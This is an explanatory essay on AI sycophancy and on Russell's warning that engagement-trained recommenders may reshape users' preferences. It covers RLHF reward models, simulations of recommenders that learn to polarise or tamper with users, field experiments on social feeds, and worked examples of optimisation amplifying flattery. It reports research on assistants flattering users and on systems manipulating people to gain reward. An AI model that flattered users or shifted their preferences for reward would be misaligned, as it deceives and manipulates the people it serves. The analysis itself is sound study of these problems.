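# AI sycophancy and Stuart Russell's warning about recommender systems

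## Russell's warning and how chat assistants are trained

In AI research, sycophancy means that a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude agrees with people, praises them or reassures them when the facts don't justify it. Developers train these assistants partly on human approval, and some researchers see the resulting sycophancy as a repeat of an older problem with social media. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described that older problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, about how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

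In a passage of about a page, Russell asks what a content-selection algorithm will do if it is built to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it shows. The best-scoring solution, he writes, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they already like to click on. A predictable user clicks on more of the items shown and so brings in more money. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm would push users towards the extremes. The consequences he lists include a resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract beneath the world's democracies and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. He considers the algorithms responsible fairly stupid, and uses them to suggest what a really intelligent machine might do with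 the wrong objective.

Russell narrows the claim in an endnote. Simple supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, may not have this effect unless a company combines it with A/B testing, trying versions on different groups of users and keeping the one that performs best. Bandit algorithms, which try out options and shift towards the most successful, and reinforcement learning algorithms will have it, Russell writes, if they use some record of the user's state or history. The warning therefore depends on how a system learns as well as how its success is measured. Its premises are open to dispute, and Russell himself called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive in a podcast for the World Economic Forum soon after his 2021 Reith Lectures.

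### How a news feed learns

Kasirzadeh and Evans, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), define a recommender system as one that sifts a vast collection of items and suggests those that look relevant to a particular user. Netflix does this with films and social media platforms with posts. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), an AI model scores each candidate post from the user's past interactions, aiming for more likes and fewer blocks. The marketing news site PPC Land describes the scores as predicted probabilities of engagement, which replace features that engineers designed by hand.

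Ranking posts in this way requires only a prediction about each post, but planning ahead usually requires reinforcement learning. A program takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a news feed in these terms. The *state* is the system's record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how often they clicked on each category of article in the last hour, six hours and day. The *action* is the next article or batch of articles. The *reward* is a measure of engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action given a state, and it is the part that learning changes.

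Russell says in the podcast that such an algorithm represents a person only as a click history, meaning the last hundred or thousand items it presented and whether the person clicked on each. Nothing in it, he says, represents the fact that human beings exist. The click history also doesn't record why someone clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The feed represents both students identically, although Alice is more likely to click next on an article about federal politics.

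Two more terms concern time. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards, which for a feed might be a single visit or a year of visits. The *horizon* is how far ahead the rewards lie that training credits to a given action. If the rewards after successive recommendations are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

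r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

out to the horizon. Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The horizon and the discount factor γ can change which item a recommender chooses, even when the reader's behavior stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader will click on a celebrity story with probability 0.6, and on each of the next two items with probability 0.6 as well. The first part of a long political series would draw a click with probability only 0.4, but a reader who has seen it clicks on each of the next two items with probability 0.8. With a horizon of one recommendation, the celebrity story has more expected clicks, 0.6 to 0.4. With a horizon of three and no discounting, the series leads by 2.0 to 1.8. With the same horizon and γ set to 0.5, the celebrity story leads again, 1.05 to 1.0.

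Russell compares the long-horizon case to a trip to San Francisco, which begins with getting out of a chair, a step that is useful only because of where it leads. The sums leave out why the later clicks come more easily. The reader may have found a series worth following, or the reader's tastes may have changed, which is the case that worries Russell.

### How a chat assistant learns

A chat assistant begins as a language model. In *pretraining*, engineers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step in ChatGPT's training.

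Human approval comes in at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which crd-workers look at several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. No company can hire enough people to judge every answer a model produces in training, so a second model learns to score responses in their place. This is the *reward model*, which many papers call a preference model.

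The step from comparisons to scores uses what statisticians call a random utility model, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out. Each response has a hidden value r, and raters tend to pick the response with the higher value, though not every time. In the most common version the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Anything that regularly influenced the raters therefore affects the score, whether it was accuracy or a pleasant manner, and because the score is a single number, it does not separate the two.

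In the next step, *optimisation*, the assistant writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant's behaviour moves away from the starting model's. Without this penalty, the assistant could start producing strange text that happens to score well.

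The terms used for the news feed also apply here. The assistant is the policy, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the reward model's score is the reward. The prompt can contain a whole earlier dialogue, so the assistant may draw on everything the user has said so far. In the basic procedure, the episode ends after one response, which the reward model scores before training moves on to another prompt. What the user goes on to say, think or want does not affect the reward.

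The user also doesn't do the scoring in basic RLHF. Paid workers compare answers during development, before the company releases the product to users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that a feed's rewards come from the user as that user is at each moment. If the feed changes someone, the changed person supplies the later clicks. An assistant that changed a user's tastes under basic RLHF would get no reward for it, because the workers had already given their ratings. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless extend Russell's argument to reward models and chatbots, and hold that many variants of RLHF can also favour influence that users may not want.

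Companies have since added to the basic procedure. AI models now make some of the comparisons in place of crowd-workers, a practice Sharma and colleagues already mentioned in 2023. By 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. For an update to GPT-4o that April, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so noticeably that OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. In its first statement, reproduced in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

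Feedback buttons such as thumbs-up partly close the gap between rater and user, because the person who presses one is both. Similarly, someone who clicks on a post is both the feed's audience and the source of its reward. But each press rates a single response, so the reward still has a short horizon.

User reactions also influence which models OpenAI launches. Before a launch, the company runs A/B tests on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns, which can reflect more than one conversation. This is a form of the outer loop in Russell's endnote, in which a company keeps whichever version users respond to best. People still make the final decision. In April 2025, they decided to launch a model partly because of good A/B results, even though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly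 off.

### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Sharma and colleagues apply the word to any case where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* limits it to endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled in the prompt. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use it for excessive agreement, flattery and validation. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a critical review of this literature, notes that one pair of researchers changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 versions of a preprint. Defined broadly enough to cover the whole subject, sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's situation do not warrant.

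*Agreement* is the simplest kind of sycophancy to show. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied that this didn't seem right and asked if it was sure. GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India.

To study *praise*, the same researchers asked several 2023 assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and less positive when the user claimed to dislike it.

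*Confident tone* is harder to classify. If a user describes a rattle in an old car's engine and plainly hopes to hear that it is nothing, the description may support at most a guess. An assistant that replies that the car is certainly fine then gives more reassurance than the evidence allows, even if the car turns out to be fine. An assistant can also sound too sure about something in which the user has no stake, such as the length of a river. Raters may reward this fault for similar reasons, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't flatter the user.

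Giving way is warranted when a user has caught a real mistake, and Sharma and colleagues concede that it is a nuanced question when a model should defer to a challenge. One can look up the answer to a question about rice production, but personal advice often has no answer to look up, so Cheng and colleagues compared AI responses with people's. They found that across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even where the query involved deception or illegality. The comparison is imperfect because people can also be too harsh or too kind, but it makes it possible to measure flattery about users' conduct.

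A flattering assistant and Russell's feed can each score well without serving the user, but they may do so in different ways. An assistant can earn higher ratings by appealing to biases the evaluator already has, such as a liking for being told that one is right. This *bias exploitation* works within a single exchange and doesn't change what the evaluator wants. *Preference modification*, the process in Russell's passage, means changing what a person wants, and a system gains from it when the changed person yields more reward later. Is the sycophancy of current assistants bias exploitation or preference modification? Would the answer be different for an assistant that remembered a user across conversations, or for one whose developers rewarded it for what happens over weeks of use?

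## How a system could gain by changing what people want

Russell's passage packs several claims into one. A system gains by changing what people want only if all of these are true:

1. People have tastes, opinions and habits that affect how they respond to what the system shows them later.
2. What the system shows them alters those tastes, opinions and habits.
3. Training credits each output with reward that arrives later.
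4. The later gain exceeds whatever the system gives up to get it.
5. The learning algorithm finds the strategy.

The first claim is hard to dispute, but it also covers changes in what people know. The reader who clicked more after starting the political series may have had the same tastes as before and just learned of one more thing worth reading. Any system rewarded for later clicks can gain from recommendations like this, and most people would welcome them. Russell makes the stronger claim that the algorithm changes what people want, not only what they know.

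Clicks alone don't show which of the two has happened. Carroll and colleagues use the term *cognitive state* for everything about a person that affects how they rate a system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and mood. They agree that someone who turns down a second breakfast hasn't really changed their preferences. But existing methods for learning from clicks or ratings pick up all these influences together, and they doubt that anyone will find a reliable way to separate them.

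The second claim is also true in some form, since advertising, political campaigning, therapy and teaching all rely on it. It is less certain how much an ordinary feed changes people, and only experiments on real users can answer that question.

How a company builds its system determines whether training credits an output with later reward. A feed that picks the post with the highest predicted chance of a click does not take next week's clicks into account. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning, which can account for later clicks.

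A system can also have a long horizon without planning ahead. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by predicted session watch time, meaning how long the viewer would keep watching during that visit. The system made one choice at a time, but the watch time it predicted included later videos in the visit, and how long someone watches those depends partly on how the current video affects them.

Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system can end up making the same choices as one trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers deploy the recommender, record how long people watch, retrain the predictor on the new data and deploy it again. Each round estimates the long-run value of every choice under the current system, then switches to the choices with the highest value. A standard reinforcement learning procedure alternates between the same two steps until it reaches the best long-term policy.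 The argument depends on accurate predictions and a stable audience, and the researchers concede that real platforms have neither. Platforms also filter and re-rank what the predictor picks, which may weaken the effect.

### More predictable or easier to satisfy

For the fourth claim to hold, a changed person must yield more reward than the original one would have. Russell argues that they would because they are more predictable. Later papers, some of which he co-wrote, usually say that the system would make people easier to satisfy, and the 2024 paper on changing reward functions cites his book for this claim. Being predictable is different from being easy to satisfy. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives a feed no reward, while someone who clicks on items at random half the time is as unpredictable as a coin toss but yields half a click per item on average.

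A feed can get more clicks from a more predictable reader when that predictability helps it choose what to show. Suppose a reader is in the mood for politics on half of all days and for sport on the other half. Each day she clicks on 80% of the items about the subject she is in the mood for, and on nothing else. If the feed cannot tell which subject she wants that day, it gets an average of 0.4 clicks per item, whichever subject it picks. If she came to want politics every day, it would get 0.8, because it would always pick the right subject, even though she would not like a good political article any more than she does now.

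A reader who becomes easier to satisfy clicks on more of the items that match their interests. If that reader started clicking on 90% of matching items instead of 80%, the feed would get more clicks even if its predictions were no more accurate.

A person can also become easier to satisfy but less predictable. If someone's chance of clicking on a partisan article rises from 30% to 50%, the feed earns more from each article, but a guess that they won't click would be right only 50% of the time, down from 70%. Evidence that feeds profit from stronger opinions would therefore not confirm Russell's explanation, which requires people with extreme views to be more predictable in what they click on. The wider worry about preference modification applies whether the change makes people easier to satisfy or more predictable.

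### A reward that depends on who the person has become

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which one fixed rule assigns a reward to each action in each state. Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people who change. They write the person's cognitive state as θ (theta) and let the reward for an action a depend on θ, so the same action can get different rewards from the same person at different times. Each action can also affect the person's next θ.

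A feed collects every click from the person as they are at that moment. Leaving the rest of the state out of the notation, it maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

up to the horizon. The paper calls this *real-time reward*. The rule for scoring an action can change from one term to the next, and the system's own earlier actions help to determine how it changes. This is the first four of Russell's claims in one line, with the size of the gain left open.

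In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories, so the first showing earns −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later showing earns +100. If the system stops, he goes back to hating them.

How good this is for the system depends on what it would have earned by leaving Bob alone. Suppose first that doing nothing earns 0 per step. Carroll and colleagues also describe an AI personal trainer in an example that they call mathematically identical, and there doing nothing earns 10 per step while the person is in her original state. The running totals for both values are:

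| Steps | Push every time | Do nothing, at 0 per step | Do nothing, at 10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 40 |

With either value, pushing gives the higher total from the third step onward. Bob originally preferred that the system never show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. That preference affects only the first term of the sum, because his changed preferences determine the later terms.

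One possible objection is that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer, and if he isn't, his original self should have set the penalty much higher than 100. With a penalty of 1,000, the system would come out ahead only at the twelfth step if doing nothing earns 0, or the thirteenth if it earns 10. Carroll and colleagues answer that the new Bob could raise his scores in the same way, and the two could keep outdoing each other indefinitely. They also doubt that scores from two versions of a person who disagree can be meaningfully added. A feed does this automatically with clicks, because it counts each one equally, before and after the user changes.

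Feeds also differ from the example in that a click-based reward has no equivalent of −100, so the strategy sacrifices less reward. When the system shows an unwelcome article, it loses only the click that a better article would have drawn, unless the designers also subtract something when people block or hide a post.

In a second numerical example from Carroll and colleagues, the person prefers to be left alone both before and after the system influences them. In their natural state, they give 5 when the system does nothing and 0 when it tries to influence them. Once influenced, they give 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns the system 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because the influenced person is easier to satisfy and gives higher scores to both actions.

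The paper defines a system's influence on a person by comparison with a baseline, which is how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. An *influence incentive* exists when every best-scoring policy makes the person develop differently from that baseline. An *influence effect* is any change the system causes, whether or not training rewarded it.

The paper defines an incentive broadly. Suppose a designer rewards a recommender only for behaving randomly. If random recommendations happen to change people, this counts as an influence incentive, even though the reward does not depend on the change. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition because accidental changes can also do harm. Russell's argument depends on the narrower case, in which the system scores better *because* the person has changed.

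Neither definition implies that the influence is bad. In the personal trainer example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want the AI to nudge her into exercising. Once it has, she feels energetic and is glad it did. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happens to Bob, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases. Whether a change is acceptable depends on things like how the system brought it about and which version of the person has the better claim to speak for them.

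### Recommenders trained on simulated users

Researchers chose the numbers in all these examples, so they show only that the argument is coherent. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested whether a learning algorithm would find the strategy on its own. They trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could shift. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and items closer to that direction were more engaging.

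At each step, the recommender offered a selection of items and the user picked one, with some randomness. The user's preferences then shifted according to a rule that the researchers adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The rule balanced keeping the enjoyment that the user's current tastes allowed against moving towards tastes that the feed seemed likely to serve well.

The researchers also made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement from anyone who ended up there. This builds in Russell's assumption about predictability.

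They then compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the current step, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. The reinforcement learner shifted users' preferences away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted recommender shifted them much less, but in the same direction. Its objective did not include later steps, so its influence was a side effect of serving users one item at a time.

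To judge these changes, the researchers picked two kinds of development that they were willing to call *safe*, rather than trying to define a good change of preferences. In one, people keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences change as they would under a recommender that shows items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The researchers then measured how far each recommender departed from these two.

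The measure takes the items that users actually chose and asks how engaging those items would have been to someone with the safe preferences. A recommender scores badly if it has turned people into users who enjoy what their former selves would have disliked. The averages over 1,000 simulated users were as follows, with small differences in the totals due to rounding:

| | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
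|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under the user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same items under the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same items under preferences shaped by random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement learner's total score was 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender's. The short-sighted recommender's total was 40% worse than that of the recommender in the last column, whose training included the safe-shift measures. The total includes ordinary engagement as well as unwanted change. The reinforcement learner did best on engagement, scoring 31% better than the short-sighted recommender, so the 35% figure understates how badly it did on the other two rows.

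The penalised recommender gets 8% less engagement than the short-sighted system and 30% less than the unpenalised reinforcement learner. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is fair for the first comparison, but a company that had already seen the unpenalised learner's engagement might not think the second difference slight.

A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a second model to predict preference changes from only the items shown and the choices made. They then used this model to simulate users and trained new recommenders on them. When they tested these recommenders on the original simulated users, the penalised one still did far better, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36. A platform with similar data might be able to check for this problem before a launch, if it also had a good theory of how people's choices reflect their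 preferences.

The researchers openly acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. They gave the simulated users preferences that shift and made certain preferences more rewarding for the system, so the study can't show that real people's preferences work this way. It does show that under those conditions, an ordinary training method can learn to change users' preferences without anyone telling it to manipulate them.

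### Polarising users in order to serve them

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that changes people's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. In their diagram of causes and effects, a recommendation can lead to reward directly, when the user clicks on it. It can also alter the user's hidden interests, which affect later clicks and so later reward. User tampering is *learnable* if this second path exists and the system can increase its reward through it, though a given system may not learn it.

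They propose identifying a system that has learned user tampering by comparing its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the recommendations differ in any situation, the system *exploits* user tampering. This test is stricter than asking whether users have changed. A feed can have large effects on people without exploiting user tampering, if it would have recommended exactly the same things to users whose preferences never changed.

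In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each drawn from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Four more users range from moderate left to strong right.

The simulation contains one rule about how opinions change. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposite side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side grows by some factor, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan. They stress that the rule greatly simplifies the real process.

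Irritating a user could increase a feed's total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article shown to the strong left user multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, a figure invented for illustration. Showing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking on it, compared with 40% for a left-wing article. But it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%, so the feed makes up the loss after eight of them. With 25 recommendations left, the net gain is about 0.7 clicks, but with only five left there would be a net loss.

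The trained recommender followed this logic. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, though few users clicked on them. In the remaining half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which these users now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change in the simulation, it recommended articles that matched their initial tastes.

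The same three phases appeared when the researchers tested the recommender on users who had not been part of its training, and again each time they repeated the training. The system had learned a general strategy that did not depend on five particular users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a crude recommender for comparison. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then kept recommending whichever source had drawn the most clicks per article. It had no strategy for polarising users, though it sometimes did so by accident, and it received about as much reward as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training produced the harmful policy even though a nearly harmless one performed about as well. But the result also means that tampering added little reward in this environment, and a less reliable learning method could easily fail to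 find such a small advantage.

### Whether a real system would find the strategy

Learning to change people's tastes is much harder than learning what they already like. A recommender system can quickly learn that a football fan clicks on football. One article's effect on that fan's tastes a month later is tiny by comparison, and thousands of other things happen to the fan in the meantime. The system might therefore be unable to detect the benefit of changing people's tastes and never learn to do it, even if it would gain in theory.

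A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose one recommendation raises a person's chance of clicking on each of the next 1,000 items from 30% to 30.1%, which adds one click on average. The total typically varies by about 14 clicks in either direction by chance, so nobody could detect the effect in a single person. But it would start to be detectable in a comparison of about 1,700 people who saw the recommended item with 1,700 who didn't. Detecting an effect one tenth as large would take about 170,000 people in each group.

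Large platforms have that many users, so noise alone doesn't defeat Russell's argument. But a platform would have to detect such effects for a vast number of items, shown in different orders to different kinds of people, and real users vary far more than this calculation assumes. The strategy is most likely to emerge where one simple kind of influence works on many people, because the algorithm can then combine evidence from all of them.

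In their simulations, Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. Given enough practice, it provably reaches the best policy. Commercial systems more often use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates and the guarantee no longer applies. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they avoided deep Q-learning because it might have settled on a good, safe policy even when a better one that involved tampering was available. The feeds people actually use may well do the same.

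Companies could also end up changing what people want without any algorithm discovering that strategy. The A/B tests in Russell's endnote compare whole versions of a product, so they measure the combined effect of thousands of influences too small to measure individually. If one version makes people want more of what the platform offers, and they keep coming back, the company may adopt it without knowing why it did better. The company's selection process would then favor long-term effects on users, even if no algorithm was planning for them.

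### Experiments on real feeds

Since 2023, several research teams have published experiments that randomly changed what people saw on social media. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform and ran for three months around the 2020 US election. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes, including polarisation on issues and hostility towards the other party, did not change significantly.

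Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the ranking in place and cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Their experiment also lasted three months and involved more than 23,000 users. They found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance to measure.

These results are evidence against large, quick effects on political opinion, but the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. If a feed had changed their views in 2016, switching it off for three months in 2020 wouldn't necessarily reverse the change.

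An experiment on X gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several topics, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

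A shorter experiment that altered the feed more selectively did change feelings about the other side. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder what 1,256 people saw on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Moving hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down the feed shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, the result is evidence of how such content affects people, but not of what an algorithm would learn to show them.

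*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a site that resembled YouTube and was stocked with real videos. Nearly 9,000 participants received either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted ones had limited effects on opinions about policy. However, the experiment tested short-term exposure, and Russell's process could take months.

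All five studies are relevant to the claim that a system's outputs change people. Together they suggest that feeds can modestly shift some political attitudes, depending on what they show and to whom. Most of the outcomes measured were opinions about parties, politicians and policies rather than preferences for certain kinds of post. Someone can come to distrust a politician without wanting to read about politics more often.

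The studies provide much less evidence about whether training rewarded the changes. On X, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved opinions to the right, but it may have raised engagement by finding posts that suited people's existing tastes. The shift in opinion could then be a by-product of which posts did well, or of how the company had set up its ranking. None of the experiments compared an algorithm with a version trained as if people's preferences couldn't change, which is the comparison needed to show user tampering.

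A more direct test would randomly assign people to one of two otherwise identical recommenders, one rewarded only for the next click and the other for clicks over several months. Researchers could then ask people, away from the feed, what they would like to see. If the second recommender changed those answers more, and the people whose answers changed most went on to click more, that would support Russell's account of how such a system gains.

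## How training rewards flattery when an evaluator has fixed biases

An assistant can learn to flatter even if its evaluator's tastes never change. Suppose a crowd-worker has a slight, constant preference for answers that agree with the person asking. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so agreement becomes more common too. This bias exploitation doesn't require the long horizon of the recommender feed in Russell's warning.

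Real raters are less constant than an evaluator with fixed biases. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions could gradually shift which answers raters favour, and that the shift wouldn't average out if many raters worked under the same conditions. They have no data on this yet. Even if they are right, working conditions rather than the assistant would be changing the raters' preferences, so this would not be the kind of preference modification Russell describes.

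The simplest way to describe a rater's bias is to split an answer's score into two parts:

score = quality + agreement bonus

An answer's total score is its quality, meaning the score an evaluator without the bias would give it, plus a bonus for agreeing with the user. The reward model gives only the total, so an answer can make up for lower quality by agreeing more.

### How optimisation amplifies a small bonus

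In the optimisation step, a number called β (beta) sets how heavily the penalty for moving away from the starting model counts. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the probability of each answer to a prompt becomes

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The higher an answer scores, the more the exponential multiplies its old probability. A smaller β means a lighter penalty and so stronger optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses the same formula but uses β for the inverse, so that larger values mean stronger optimisation. Real training algorithms only approximate the formula.

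Here is an invented example. A user shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw, and the assistant can reply candidly or flatteringly. The candid answer scores 1.0. The flattering answer has a quality of only 0.8, but an agreement bonus of 0.4 brings its score to 1.2. Before optimisation, the assistant gives the flattering answer 30% of the time. Its share then changes as follows:

| | Before optimisation | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
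|---|---|---|---|
| With the agreement bonus | 30% | 54% | 76% |
| Without the bonus | 30% | 14% | 5% |

When β is 0.1, the flattering answer's 0.2-point lead multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. Odds of 30 to 70 become about 222 to 70, a 76% chance of flattery. Without the bonus, the flattering answer trails by 0.2 points, so training divides the odds by about 7.4 instead.

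Nobody's wants have changed in this example. The bonus is 0.4 before training and 0.4 afterwards.

The raters' bias can also be small. Under the formula that links scores to raters' choices, a lead of 0.2 points means that raters pick the flattering answer about 55% of the time. After optimisation, the model gives that answer 76% of the time, because optimisation moves probability towards the higher-scoring answer rather than matching the proportions in the raters' choices. The smaller β is, the more probability it moves.

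Flattery can become less common during training even when the evaluator is biased. If the bonus were only 0.1, the flattering answer would score 0.9, and its share would fall to about 14% at a β of 0.1. An unbiased score would reduce it much further, to 5%, so a developer who saw only the decline could miss the bias. The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so only 1% of the time, the original bonus of 0.4 would raise this to about 7%.

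Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the assistant write several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Researchers call this *best-of-N*. If the assistant flatters 30% of the time, a batch of four answers has a 76% chance of including at least one flattering answer, which the reward model in this example always scores highest. With sixteen answers, the chance is more than 99%.

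Real answers vary more than this, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that average scores can then be misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that candid answers always score 1.0, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0.8 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 1.6. Flattering answers average only 0.88, and weak optimisation, with β at 1, reduces their share from 30% to 28%. But stronger optimisation, with β at 0.1, raises their share to about 95%, and almost all of these are the charming kind. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would wrongly conclude that optimising harder would also reduce flattery.

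To find out how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the same researchers took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy as the number of answers grew, and on the rest it reduced sycophancy.

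### Agreement in human ratings

Human raters are the obvious source of an agreement bonus. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices, other things being equal. No single feature changed the chance that workers would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Workers also favored truthful answers, so they were rewarding both quality and agreement.

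In a second test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with each one, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the agreeing answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

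Crowd-workers also preferred the corrections that came with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging answers to someone else's question and had no internet access. Some may have been unable to tell which answer was true, so their mistakes don't necessarily show that they liked being told they were right.

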